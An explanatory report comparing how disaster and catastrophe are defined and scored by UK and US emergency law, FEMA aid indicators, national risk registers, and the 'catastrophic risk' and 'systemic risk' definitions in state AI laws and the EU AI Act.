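The UK Parliament's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* defines an emergency as an event or situation that "threatens serious damage" to human welfare or the environment in a place in the United Kingdom, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. Damage to human welfare includes death, illness, injury, homelessness and damage to property. The Act sets no minimum for any of these. A threat is enough, so a cracked dam can be an emergency before any flooding occurs. The word "situation" also avoids some arguments about when an event began.

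The Act can define emergencies this loosely because the definition appears in the part that gives local responders duties to plan, and which emergencies a responder must plan for depends on what that responder does. Planners then need a way to rank the possible emergencies, so the government also scores individual risks in its National Risk Register.

Under the Stafford Act, the main U.S. federal law on disaster aid, the president decides whether an event is a "major disaster". The U.S. Code's *Definitions* section for the act sets two conditions. The event must be a natural catastrophe, such as a hurricane or drought, or a fire, flood or explosion "regardless of cause". The president must also determine that the damage is severe enough to warrant major disaster assistance to supplement what state and local governments can do. This second condition is a capacity test, but it is rather circular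 because it defines a major disaster by whether the damage warrants major disaster assistance.

The Stafford Act's list of causes for a "major disaster" can exclude very harmful events. It does not mention disease, and the Congressional Research Service's *Would an Influenza Pandemic Qualify as a Major Disaster* examined whether a pandemic could count. The answer matters because the Act's other category, "emergency", releases different kinds and amounts of aid. In 2020 the president approved major disaster declarations for Covid-19 in every state. A long power cut caused by faulty software would raise a similar problem. Unless it started a fire or an explosion, it would fit much more easily under "emergency", which covers any occasion when the president decides that federal help is needed to save lives or protect property and public health.

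A third American term, "catastrophic incident", covers something worse than an ordinary disaster. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* defines it as any disaster, natural or caused by people, that leads to "extraordinary levels of casualties or damage", mass evacuations, or severe disruption of, for example, the economy, national morale or government functions in an area. The definition gives no number of casualties that counts as extraordinary. A catastrophic incident may rapidly exceed the resources of state and local government and the private sector, but it doesn't have to. The power cut could qualify, since the definition covers disasters of any cause.

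That vagueness does little harm where Congress used the term. Federal agencies must write plans for supplying food, water, shelter and other basic needs after a catastrophic incident, and they can do that without knowing whether the threshold is 2,000 deaths or 5,000.

### How FEMA puts a number on capacity

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) advises the president on requests for aid and needs a more definite measure than "sufficient severity". For its Public Assistance programme, which pays for work such as clearing debris and repairing public buildings, FEMA divides the estimated cost of assistance by the state's population. Under a 1999 regulation in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Factors considered when evaluating a Governor's request for a major disaster declaration*, a result of $1 per person, adjusted each year for consumer prices, indicates that the disaster might warrant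 federal help. FEMA's *Per Capita Impact Indicator and Project Thresholds* lists the adjusted figure as $1.11 for 2004 and $1.89 for 2025, and PolicyRisk's *FEMA Tweaks Disaster Aid Math* (2026) gives $2.01 from October 1, 2026.

A second, much higher figure helps determine the federal share of eligible costs, which is normally 75%. FEMA's *Notice of Adjustment of Statewide Per Capita Indicator* (2026) sets this year's indicator for recommending a larger share, up to 90%, at $189 per person in federal spending on the disaster. The table applies both figures to the most and least populous states.

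| | California | Wyoming |
|---|---|---|
| Population in the 2020 Census | 39,538,223 | 576,851 |
| Indicator for aid, at $2.01 per person | $79.5 million | $1.16 million |
| Indicator for a larger federal share, at $189 per person | $7.47 billion | $109 million |

A flood that did $20 million of damage covered by the programme would come to about $35 per person in Wyoming, or 17 times the indicator for aid, and about 51 cents per person in California, or a quarter of the indicator. The assumption is that a state can raise a certain amount of money per resident, so California should be able to pay for a disaster 69 times as large as Wyoming could.

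If the damage in Wyoming were $160 million instead, the federal share at 75% would be $120 million, above the $109 million threshold. FEMA could then recommend raising the federal share to 90%, which would reduce the state's share from $40 million to $16 million.

A statewide average can hide severe damage in one county. If the $20 million flood in California fell entirely on a county of 20,000 people, it would cost $1,000 per resident. FEMA therefore also has a countywide indicator, now $5.03 per resident. The Maryland Department of Emergency Management's *FEMA PA Thresholds and Indicators FFY2025* multiplies the countywide rate by each county's census population. At the current rate, Kent County in Maryland, with 19,198 people, has an indicator of about $97,000, and Montgomery County, with just over a million, has one of $5.3 million. The regulation allows officials to recommend aid because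 of extraordinary local damage even when the statewide figure is too low.

Officials also subtract any insurance that was in force or that the law required. They consider other disasters in the previous 12 months, since a state may already have spent its reserves. If a state can show that its building code kept the damage down, they take that into account, because otherwise a state could lose aid by preparing well.

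None of this gives a state a right to aid, and a low damage figure does not rule aid out. *Disaster Declaration Criteria*, a fact sheet on the website of Representative Brian Babin, explains that the Stafford Act forbids the government to refuse assistance solely because of an arithmetic formula or a sliding scale based on income or population. The $2.01 indicator informs a recommendation, but the president makes the decision. The closest thing to a fixed threshold is a minimum of $1 million in damage per disaster, which FEMA set because it expected even the least populous states to cover that much. In 1999 the minimum applied to every state with fewer than a million people. FEMA does not index it, and even Wyoming's indicator is now higher, so the minimum no longer affects any state.

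The per-person figure is a crude measure of capacity because it ignores wealth. Two states with three million people each would both have an indicator of about $6 million, even if one had taxable resources of $60,000 per person and the other had $90,000. Paying that amount would take a 50% larger share of the poorer state's resources. FEMA uses better measures when it considers aid to individuals and families. The main factors are the state's fiscal capacity, including its taxable resources, and uninsured losses to homes and belongings. If those aren't decisive, officials consider factors such as poverty, casualties and whether hospitals or water treatment were disrupted for more than 72 hours. No single number determines that decision, so a governor would find it harder to predict.

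### Global catastrophe without a number

The definition of "catastrophic incident" comes from the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which Congress passed as part of that year's defence bill. The Act also defines two larger dangers. Global catastrophic risk is the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Existential risk is "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". Neither definition includes a number of deaths or a sum of money. An earlier Senate version, as summarised in ProPublica's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), referred to events that could "harm, set back, or destroy" civilisation. The final text drops "destroy" but presumably still covers events that would destroy civilisation, since they would also harm it.

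Existential risk is in principle the easier of the two definitions to apply, because extinction is a fairly definite outcome. Covid-19 is a hard case for the other, because people could reasonably disagree about whether it set back civilisation, even though it killed millions of people and closed schools on every inhabited continent.

The Act lists pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes and sudden climate change as examples of threats, along with threats from the "use and development of emerging technologies", but does not name AI. It required the Secretary of Homeland Security to report to Congress within a year and then every ten years. Each report must include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences.

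The department and FEMA asked a centre run by RAND, a research organisation, to carry out the assessment. RAND's *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) announced the result on October 31, 2024, about ten months after the first report to Congress was due. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, interpreted "emerging technologies" as AI and synthetic biology, and assessed AI as one of six hazards.

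They could estimate some of the likelihoods. For example, based on geological records, the largest volcanic eruptions occur about once every 15,000 years on average. They called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain", because it depends on human decisions and there is little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling. They thought AI could worsen other risks, such as nuclear war and pandemics, and destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure. Their list of ways to reduce each risk has no entry for responding to and recovering from an AI catastrophe, because they considered the possible pathways and outcomes too uncertain.

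That was a fair summary of the evidence in 2024. But the next report is not due until December 2033, and although ten years is a sensible interval for reports on volcanoes, it is very long for AI.

Willis and colleagues also considered a numerical definition from a paper submitted to UNDRR, which described global catastrophic risks as those causing more than 10 million deaths or more than $10 trillion in damage. They pointed out that cardiovascular disease kills over 20 million people every year, yet the definition evidently isn't meant to include it. The definition must therefore have an unstated condition that the event is new or sudden, which would also seem to exclude gradual harm such as continuing damage from climate change. Counting only deaths and dollars also leaves out the collapse of a government. Willis and colleagues used the threshold alongside other measures and included slow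 harms, such as a gradual breakdown of civilisation as people build AI into critical infrastructure.

A threshold of 10 million deaths would also have left it unclear whether Covid-19 was a catastrophe, because confirmed deaths are below that number while estimates that include unrecorded deaths are well above it.

### Discretion and predictability

Under EM-DAT's criteria, a storm that leaves 100 people homeless is a disaster whether it hits Tokyo or an island of 300 people. Under a test of whether an event exceeds local capacity to cope, only the storm on the island would be a disaster. A capacity test can also cover kinds of harm that nobody thought to list. For example, a software failure that shut every hospital in a region for a week but killed fewer than ten people would fall below a ten-death threshold, yet still overwhelm the officials trying to move the patients.

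These definitions require someone to judge whether an event qualifies, usually under pressure and sometimes with a political interest in the answer. A governor has reason to argue that the state is overwhelmed, and a president may be more sympathetic to some governors than to others. Discretion even affects the EM-DAT database, because a declared emergency or an appeal for foreign aid is enough for an event to be included. If a government doesn't ask for help, out of pride or secrecy, its disasters are slightly less likely to appear there.

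A capacity test also works much better after an event than before it. After the river floods the town, officials can count the boats and see that they are 24 short. A company deciding whether a product is dangerous enough to need a safety plan would have to guess where an accident might happen and how many ambulances would be available there. It can better estimate whether 50 people might die. A count is therefore more reasonable for legal duties that apply in advance and carry fines, even though it ignores resilience. The choice is less obvious for the officials who receive incident reports (in California, the state's emergency office), because they may have to organise the response.

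FEMA's indicator is a compromise that AI legislators could have considered. A governor can calculate it quickly, and it rises with prices and the state's population. It works because a state has a known population and the damage stays within known borders. Harm from an AI model could be spread thinly over 40 countries, and it would then be unclear whose capacity should count.

Earlier disasters also reduce a state's capacity to respond. A state that has just paid for two hurricanes may need help with a flood it could have managed a year earlier. FEMA's officials can allow for that when they look at the previous 12 months, but under a single-incident rule they could not consider the earlier hurricanes.

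## How national risk registers grade impact and likelihood

A national risk register is a government's list of the worst emergencies it thinks could happen. FEMA can assess a flood's damage afterward, but officials compiling a register have to compare a pandemic with a dam collapse before either has happened. They need a common scale for very different kinds of harm and a way to show that some emergencies are much more likely than others.

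The UK's National Risk Register (NRR) is the public version of a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment. The UK government published the latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), on July 14. It covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the government's accompanying *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

### Choosing the scenario

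Officials first decide whether a risk belongs in the assessment. An older version of the method, in an exhibit published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), generally required evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that the event would happen in the next year. Attacks could also qualify if there was credible evidence that somebody had the intent and ability to carry them out and that the country was vulnerable.

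The department or agency responsible for the risk then works with experts on a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible form of the risk, excluding highly unlikely variations. In the 2026 pandemic scenario, up to half the population falls ill. The scenario isn't a forecast, and most pandemics would presumably be milder.

A risk's scores on the register depend on where officials draw the line between "worst plausible" and "highly unlikely". Suppose hydrologists think that, in the next five years, a particular river has a 20% chance of a flood that kills 30 people and a 2% chance of one that kills 300. Planners could reasonably pick either as their scenario, so the register could show the river's flood risk as likely but modest or as unlikely but serious. An insurer's catastrophe model would include both floods, along with thousands of others, but a single scenario is much easier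 to plan around.

### Scoring the impact

Officials score the scenario from 0 to 5 on each of seven dimensions: human welfare, public behaviour (including outrage), essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. The previous edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), gives the cut-offs for three of the indicators they use:

| Level | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
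|---|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2, limited | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
| 3, moderate | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4, significant | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1,000 | More than 2,000 | Tens of billions |

Casualties here include injuries, illness and mental health effects. The casualty bands overlap at 17, 18 and 400, presumably by mistake. The 2026 edition seems to have kept at least the middle of the scale, since Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* (2026) describes a "moderate" impact as up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions.

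The valley flood described earlier would get quite different scores for deaths and economic loss. Its nine deaths would only just reach level 2, but a loss of £1.4 billion would be level 4. Fifty-one deaths, just above the figure in California's AI law, would be level 3.

The scale for deaths is logarithmic, with upper limits of 8, 40, 200 and 1,000, each five times the one before. Costs increase tenfold per level, so the cost equated with one death rises from level to level. If "millions" means anything up to £10 million, the top of level 1 equates 8 deaths with £10 million, or £1.25 million per death. The top of level 4 equates 1,000 deaths with £10 billion, or £10 million per death. These values per death are probably an unintended side effect of choosing convenient multiples for each column.

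The top level has no upper limit. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, yet it would get the same score for deaths as a disaster that killed 1,001. If the bands continued to widen by a factor of five, Covid-19 would be at level 8. The difference doesn't matter much to a hospital planner, who would need every available bed in both cases, but it would matter to anyone who wanted to use the scale to distinguish a national disaster from a global one.

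The scores also focus on harm within the UK, even when the event happens abroad. The 2025 edition rates an overseas humanitarian crisis caused by a natural hazard as moderate, and deaths in such a crisis mostly don't count toward the score.

Officials then combine the seven scores into one, but the 2025 edition does not give a formula for this. The 2026 guide describes the overall impact as "driven by the most severe consequences" across the dimensions, which suggests something close to taking the highest score. Swiss Re's database is similar in that an event can qualify on deaths alone or on losses alone.

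### Estimating the likelihood

The likelihood score is the chance that the scenario happens at least once within a set period. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards, and two years for malicious risks such as terrorism and cyber attacks, because those threats can change much faster.

Officials estimate the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards using data, models and expert analysis. Terrorist plots have no records comparable to those for rainfall, so for malicious risks officials assess the attackers' intent and capability and the vulnerability of the targets, then express the result as a percentage.

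The table converts the UK bands into approximate return periods, assuming that the chance is the same every year.

| Score | Chance within the period | Return period if the period is five years | Return period if the period is two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Over 2,500 years | Over 1,000 years |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 500–2,500 years | 200–1,000 years |
| 3 | 1–5% | 100–500 years | 40–200 years |
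| 4 | 5–25% | 18–100 years | 7.5–40 years |
| 5 | Above 25% | Under 18 years | Under 7.5 years |

The 1-in-200-year loss that European insurers must be able to survive has a 2.5% chance of happening within five years (1 − 0.995^5), so it would score 3 for likelihood. The valley flood, a 1-in-50-year event, has a 9.6% chance and would score 4.

Using one scale for both kinds of risk allows only a rough comparison, although the UK government wrote in 2025 that it allows "like-for-like comparison". A cyber attack and a flood can both score 4, but if each has a 10% chance within its own period, the attack is about two and a half times as likely as the flood in any one year. Anyone dividing a budget between the two should adjust for this.

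The labels can also mislead. Intelligence analysts' standard term for a 5–25% chance is "highly unlikely", whereas the 2026 guide labels the same range "high". Both are defensible, because a 10% chance is low for rain tomorrow but high for a pandemic that infects half the country.

The lowest likelihood band is very wide. If the old entry test still applied, the band would stretch from 1 in 2,500 years to 1 in 100,000 years, a factor of 40. The largest volcanic eruptions would be in the same band as an accident five times as likely.

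### Putting both scores on a matrix

The register plots each risk on a grid, with impact on one side and likelihood on the other. Since the bands for likelihood also widen by a factor of five, risks along a diagonal of the grid have roughly similar average death tolls:

- a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths averages 10 deaths
- a 5% chance of 200 deaths averages 10 deaths
- a 25% chance of 40 deaths averages 10 deaths

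The grid still puts a rare disaster with 1,000 deaths in a different place from a likelier one with 40. Average financial losses don't follow the same pattern. A 1% chance of a £10 billion loss averages £100 million, four times as much as a 25% chance of a £100 million loss.

Each dot looks more precise than it is, so the register gives confidence ratings and draws lines from each dot to show the range of uncertainty. For a large digital outage, a new entry in 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported a likelihood from 1% to more than 25% and an impact from moderate to catastrophic. That range covers nine of the grid's 25 boxes.

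Some dots also stand for several risks. The government groups its most sensitive scenarios, such as attacks on different kinds of infrastructure, and plots the average of their scores. This protects secrets, but the average can understate how serious one scenario is when the others in its group are milder.

### A water failure, step by step

The failure of a region's water supply is a good test of the method because its score has recently changed so much.

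Grading starts with a scenario. The Cabinet Office's *Water infrastructure failure or loss of drinking water*, written for the 2023 edition of the UK's National Risk Register, describes the sudden failure of one or more treatment works in a region. The taps run dry, or the water is unsafe to drink even after boiling. Engineers can't reroute enough water from elsewhere. Water companies have to provide an alternative supply within 24 hours, so people would queue for bottled water. Hospitals, schools and prisons would struggle to stay open.

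Next come the seven impact scores. Suppose officials gave the failure these, which are invented:

| Dimension | Score |
|---|---|
| Human welfare | 3 |
| Public behaviour | 3 |
| Essential services | 5 |
| Economy | 3 |
| Environment | 2 |
| Security | 1 |
| International relations | 0 |

The failure would be rated a limited risk if the scores were averaged (2.4) but catastrophic if only the highest counted (5). The rating can therefore depend as much on how the scores are combined as on the scores themselves.

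The 2025 matrix rated the water failure as minor, the lowest level of impact. The 2026 edition raised it four levels to catastrophic, the highest, because further analysis had found much more serious effects on essential services than officials had expected. On the scale for deaths, the same rise would mean going from at most eight deaths to more than 1,000. Officials don't necessarily expect that many deaths, since disruption to services could account for the higher score.

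The 2026 guide also warns that if hundreds of thousands of customers lost their water, or an outage lasted for weeks, the standard response could be overwhelmed and officials might have to consider evacuation. This is close to the capacity tests disaster agencies use. Responders' difficulties can affect the register's result through the essential services dimension, but the register has no separate score for whether responders can cope.

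The last step is to grade likelihood. The risk has a 5–25% chance of occurring within five years, the same as a pandemic. BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) therefore identified the two as the most severe risks in the new edition.

A cyber attack on a water company has its own entry. It is listed as only a moderate risk, with a 5–25% chance in two years, although Infosecurity Magazine reported that recovery could take several months. Two scenarios that both leave many people short of water are therefore two levels apart on impact, so the register has no single impact rating for losing the water supply.

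A big revision like the one for water is a good sign for planners, because it means they have learned something and can now order more tankers. Such a revision would be a much bigger problem if legal duties depended on the score, because a water company could go from having no duties to having the heaviest ones without any change to its pipes.

### Adding up the harm in Switzerland

The Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection also publishes a national risk analysis, but it expresses the total harm in francs. It estimates the damage on about a dozen indicators, such as deaths, injuries, lost assets and interrupted supplies, converts each estimate into money, and adds them up.

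Suppose a storm kills 100 people, destroys property worth 400 million francs and causes power cuts that the analysts value at 300 million. If they valued each death at 5 million francs (an invented figure), the total would be 1.2 billion francs. Every kind of harm adds to this total, whereas under a method that takes only the highest score, a disaster that is fairly bad in six ways can rank below one that is terrible in one way and otherwise harmless.

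The Swiss approach requires officials to put an explicit price on a life, which many people dislike. The British table also equates deaths with money, but less consistently. Effects such as public outrage or damage to international relations are harder to price, and any figure for them would be close to a guess.

Swiss analysts also describe three versions of each hazard, at increasing levels of intensity. For the river that might kill 30 people or 300, they could describe both floods. For deliberate attacks, they judge how plausible an attack is instead of estimating how often it would happen. This avoids false precision but makes it harder to compare an attack with a storm. The Dutch government's analysts stay closer to the British approach, scoring each risk on several criteria, but they combine the scores using explicit weights.

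### Why chronic risks have a separate analysis

The NRR covers acute risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response. Until 2020 it also included chronic risks, which are continuing problems that erode the country's security, economy or way of life. The UK government now covers these separately in its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025. It lists 26 risks, including climate change, antimicrobial resistance and the effects of AI.

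Its introduction explains that the "systemic and enduring nature" of these risks makes probabilistic assessments less effective. For example, antimicrobial resistance already kills people, so the chance that it will happen at least once in the next five years is 100%, which doesn't help a planner. Its impact is also hard to score, because the score depends on how many years of harm officials decide to count.

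The analysis uses methods from futures research instead. Officials first gathered evidence on the current state of each risk and had experts challenge it. They then used existing scenarios and workshops to explore how the risk might develop, and mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect one another. In one example, which combines three chronic risks, criminals use AI to design better ransomware, companies try to hire more people to defend themselves, and there aren't enough skilled workers to fill the jobs.

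This is probably a better way to think about slow problems than plotting them on a grid, but it doesn't rank them. Suppose a chronic problem killed 300 people a year, one or two at a time. After ten years it would have killed 3,000, three times the number needed for a catastrophic score, but it would still have no score. A minister comparing it with a flood would have to rely on a written description.

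According to the UK government, officials who update an acute risk must now provide evidence of how chronic risks contribute to it or make it worse. AI can therefore affect the score for a cyber attack even though AI itself has no score in the register.

Four members of Parliament (Berry, Collins and colleagues, 2026) asked the government in April 2026 to release its analysis for managing four of the chronic technology risks, including AI. The government had published assessments of three of these risks in July 2025, with examples of measures against them. It had withheld the fourth assessment, on end-to-end encryption, because it was still reviewing the subject.

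### What critics said and what the government changed

A House of Lords committee on risk planning argued in 2021 that the government kept too much of its risk assessment from the people who would have to respond to an emergency. The Royal Academy of Engineering then reviewed the method for the government. According to the University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review*, the academy's recommendations led the government to separate out chronic risks and to include alternative scenarios where they would require different planning. The government also declassified more information than ever before.

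The current method also looks further ahead. The older one in the Covid-19 Inquiry's exhibit considered whether a risk could happen in the next two years, compared with five years now for accidents and natural hazards. This is an improvement, but five years is still short for a reservoir or power station that will operate for decades.

The most damaging criticism of the register followed the Covid-19 pandemic. Before 2023, the register's main pandemic scenario was an illness like influenza. The UK government has said it expected plans for influenza to overlap considerably with plans for other airborne diseases. In its first report, in July 2024, the Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic and had relied too much on a single scenario. A scenario can be severe enough and still have the wrong details. For example, planning for many deaths from influenza doesn't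 prepare a government to run mass testing or keep schools closed for months.

In reply, the government said it would use multiple and more varied scenarios and add measures of impact where appropriate. The 2026 edition plans for "disease X", a pathogen nobody has identified yet. This makes the plan less dependent on influenza, but any scenario still requires assumptions about how a disease spreads and whom it kills.

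Another criticism is that the register considers emergencies one at a time. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee complained in *Are we ready?* (2026), published in November, that existing plans deal with a power cut or a cyber attack but not with several emergencies that happen together or trigger each other. In March, the Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026) had said in *National Security*, a written answer to Parliament, that the government encourages policymakers to identify linked and compound risks at every update.

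The peers' criticism is only partly fair. The register's scenario for a national power outage already includes the rapid failure of water, sewage, fuel and communications, so it does allow for one failure causing others. Combinations of unrelated emergencies are harder to include. The eight "linked scenarios" in the 2026 edition appear to be variants of a single risk, such as coastal and river flooding, rather than combinations of different disasters.

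Overlapping emergencies are more likely than the low probability of each one might suggest. If the 87 risks were independent and each had a 3% chance of happening in five years, there would be about a 74% chance of at least two happening in that time. Their effects could overlap even if the events were months apart, because recovery can take years.

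## What the AI laws say, compared with the older definitions

California, New York and Illinois define "catastrophic risk" in the same words, apart from details such as "fifty" for "50". The definition sets thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion in a single incident. It also requires the risk to be foreseeable and material, and the incident to involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon.

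The EU's AI Act sets no such numbers. It uses "systemic risk" for harm that an advanced model might cause, and "serious incident" for harm that an AI system has already caused.

The table compares the versions in force or about to take effect in December 2026. For the states, it uses AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) and the Illinois Act as published by the state's General Assembly. For the EU, it uses the European Commission's *Article 3*, which lists the AI Act's definitions, and its *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a set of voluntary commitments for companies that must comply with the AI Act. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 but did not change either definition.

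| | "Catastrophic risk" in California, New York and Illinois | "Systemic risk" in the EU | "Serious incident" in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casualty threshold | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured | None | One death, or serious harm to one person's health |
| Money threshold | More than $1 billion | None, but the impact on the EU market must be "significant" | None, but harm to property must be "serious" |
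| Losses counted | Tangible and intangible property (California and New York exclude falls in share values) | Effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society | Harm to health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment |
| Single-incident rule | Yes | No | Covers one incident or malfunction, but one victim is enough |
| Causal link | The company's work on the model must "materially contribute" to the harm | The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models | The AI system must lead to the harm "directly or indirectly" |
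| Likelihood | "Foreseeable and material" | "Actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects | Irrelevant, because the harm has happened |
| Listed causes | Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; an unsupervised cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft; evading control | None in the Act; the Code names the same four kinds of weapon, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation | None |

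### How the state definition works

PCS can assign a serial number to a storm without finding anyone responsible for it, but the state AI laws impose duties on developers, so they have to connect the harm to a developer. They require that the model did something on the list, and that the company's development, storage, use or deployment of it "materially contribute" to the harm.

A material contribution can be much less than the whole cause. Suppose a terrorist buys laboratory equipment, recruits a chemist, and uses a model to solve the last problem in making a nerve agent. The model has probably made a material contribution, even though several people did more. Only correcting the spelling in the terrorist's manifesto would not be a material contribution. The laws contain no rule for cases in between, so courts would have to decide them individually.

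All three laws exclude information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. If a chemistry textbook explains the step that the terrorist asked about, the model's answer doesn't count. This is reasonable, because the terrorist could have found the step in the textbook if the model had refused. It is harder to say whether the exclusion covers instructions that a model assembles from scattered remarks in 200 papers, since no single source offered anything similar. The laws also exclude lawful activity of the federal government, so a developer doesn't have to treat lawful military use of its model as a catastrophic risk. Another exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software when the model made no material contribution. It seems redundant, because such harm already falls outside the definition.

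The list of causes narrows the definition considerably. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a hacker uses a model to shut down a power grid but chooses the targets and approves each step, the attack seems to fall outside the definition, regardless of how many people die. It might well count if the hacker gave the model a goal and left it to run unsupervised. The EU Code has no such condition and covers risks from "enabling" large-scale cyberattacks, which would include the hacker's attack.

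Ordinary mistakes are mostly outside the state definition too. If a model miscalculated drug doses and killed 60 hospital patients, the definition would cover this only if the same conduct by a human would have been murder or assault, or if the model had evaded somebody's control. EM-DAT has nearly the opposite rule, since it counts accidents and leaves out deliberate attacks. A researcher who used the two definitions to compare AI disasters with industrial ones would be counting rather different events, even if the thresholds were the same.

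The single-incident rule is also less clear than it looks. The phrase "arising from a single incident" probably applies to the deaths as well as the property damage. If it didn't, the list of causes that depends on it wouldn't apply to the deaths either, and the law would cover deaths from any cause. But a lawyer could argue that the phrase limits only the property damage, because it comes straight after it. More seriously, none of the three lists of definitions explains what an "incident" is.

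Suppose an unsupervised model runs a fraud that takes $20,000 from each of 60,000 people over six months, or $1.2 billion. Under PCS's test for cyber events, these losses would count as one event because they have a common source. A 168-hour clause would include only the losses that began within one week. The state laws contain neither rule, nor anything like the federal terrorism insurance programme's $200 million trigger, which adds up losses from all certified attacks in a calendar year.

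### What the EU counts instead

A risk is systemic under the AI Act if it meets three conditions. It must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model is widely used or because of its effects on areas such as health and security. And it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which includes the companies that build products on the model.

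The last condition closely resembles what insurers call accumulation. If 3,000 companies run their customer service on one model, a flaw in the model could expose all their customers' data. Each leak might be small, and they might happen in different months. The EU definition has no single-incident rule, so a developer can consider the leaks together.

The European Commission's Code adds six characteristics that help a company decide whether a risk is systemic. A risk is a stronger candidate if it

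- grows with the model's capabilities
- grows with the number of people the model reaches
- can materialise faster than people can respond
- can set off other risks
- is difficult or impossible to reverse
- lets a few people or events do disproportionate harm.

None of these includes a number, although the Code does use numbers elsewhere. Its glossary describes one class of outside attacker as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend.

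A definition without thresholds avoids the problem of inflation, and a company can't escape it by predicting a death toll just below a cutoff. But it is much harder to apply, because two careful companies could reasonably disagree about whether the same model's impact would be "significant".

The link to the most advanced models causes a different problem, because the frontier moves. Suppose only the best models can help a novice make a nerve agent this year, but mid-range models can do it in three years' time. The danger would then be greater, since more people would have access to it, but it would no longer be so clearly "specific" to the most advanced capabilities. California's definition doesn't have this problem, because 51 deaths are 51 deaths whatever other models can do. (Its computation threshold for frontier models can still leave the cheaper model out.)

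The definition of a serious incident is easier to apply, because one death is enough. It also covers breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, which none of the insurance or disaster definitions include. Its test for infrastructure is strict, though, because the disruption must be "serious and irreversible". Engineers can usually restore power, so a three-day blackout might not qualify unless it also hurt somebody or did serious damage.

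### SB 53's thresholds on the older scales

The smallest events above California's thresholds involve 51 victims or slightly more than $1 billion of damage. The next table shows where those figures fall on the older scales. It converts $1 billion to about £750 million, assuming an exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound.

| Older measure | Relevant band or threshold | SB 53's figure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
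| UK scale (2025), deaths | Level 3 is 41–200 | 51 deaths | 3 out of 5 |
| UK scale (2025), casualties | Level 2 is 17–80 | 51 serious injuries | 2 out of 5 |
| UK scale (2025), economic cost | Level 3 is hundreds of millions of pounds | About £750 million | 3 out of 5 |
| EM-DAT, deaths | 10 | 51 deaths | 5.1 times the threshold |
| Swiss Re, dead or missing | 20 | 51 deaths | 2.6 times |
| Swiss Re, injured | 50 | 51 serious injuries | About the same |
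| Swiss Re, economic loss | $136.3 million | $1 billion | 7.3 times |
| PCS, United States | $25 million insured | $1 billion | 40 times |
| PCS, cyber | $250 million insured | $1 billion | 4 times |

An event can therefore be catastrophic in California when its death toll would be only "moderate" in the UK, where a catastrophic toll is more than 1,000. An incident that kills 30 people and seriously injures 21 would also be catastrophic in California, which adds deaths and serious injuries together for a total of 51. The UK government scores deaths and casualties separately and would give each a 2, which is below "moderate".

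These scores are for single measures, whereas the UK's overall impact score combines seven dimensions, so 51 deaths alone don't determine it. If the victims died because a cyberattack had closed every hospital in a region, the score for essential services could be much higher than 3, and the overall score would probably rise too. If they died in one building and nothing else stopped working, the overall score might stay at 3.

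California's threshold and the UK's top level serve different purposes, so California's is not necessarily too low just because the UK reserves the word "catastrophic" for something 20 times as deadly. The UK's top level helps planners identify emergencies that would strain the whole country. California's threshold determines which risks a company has to write about, and writing about a risk costs far less than building hospitals for it. The UK scores also mainly measure harm inside the country, whereas SB 53 has no geographical limit on victims, so 51 deaths across five continents would count if one incident caused them.

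The comparison with PCS also needs adjusting, because PCS counts only insured losses. If insurers covered half of a $1 billion loss, PCS would record $500 million, which is 20 times its American threshold. Swiss Re's threshold for economic loss is a better match, although it isn't limited to property.

That limit could matter a lot for AI. California's definition of property includes intangible property, so money stolen from a bank account presumably counts. Lost income is less certain. Suppose an unsupervised model shuts down a carmaker's factories for a month, costing it $2 billion in profits but damaging only a few million dollars' worth of equipment and data. The UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre would count the business interruption. A Californian court might decide that the lost profits were not property, which would put the incident far below the threshold.

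### Money and people

The state laws set their thresholds at $1 billion and 50 people, which comes to $20 million per person:

$1,000,000,000 ÷ 50 = $20,000,000

The same division for Swiss Re's economic loss threshold gives about $6.8 million per death ($136.3 million ÷ 20), $2.7 million per injury and $68,150 per person made homeless. These ratios can't be calculated for the EU definitions because they have no money threshold.

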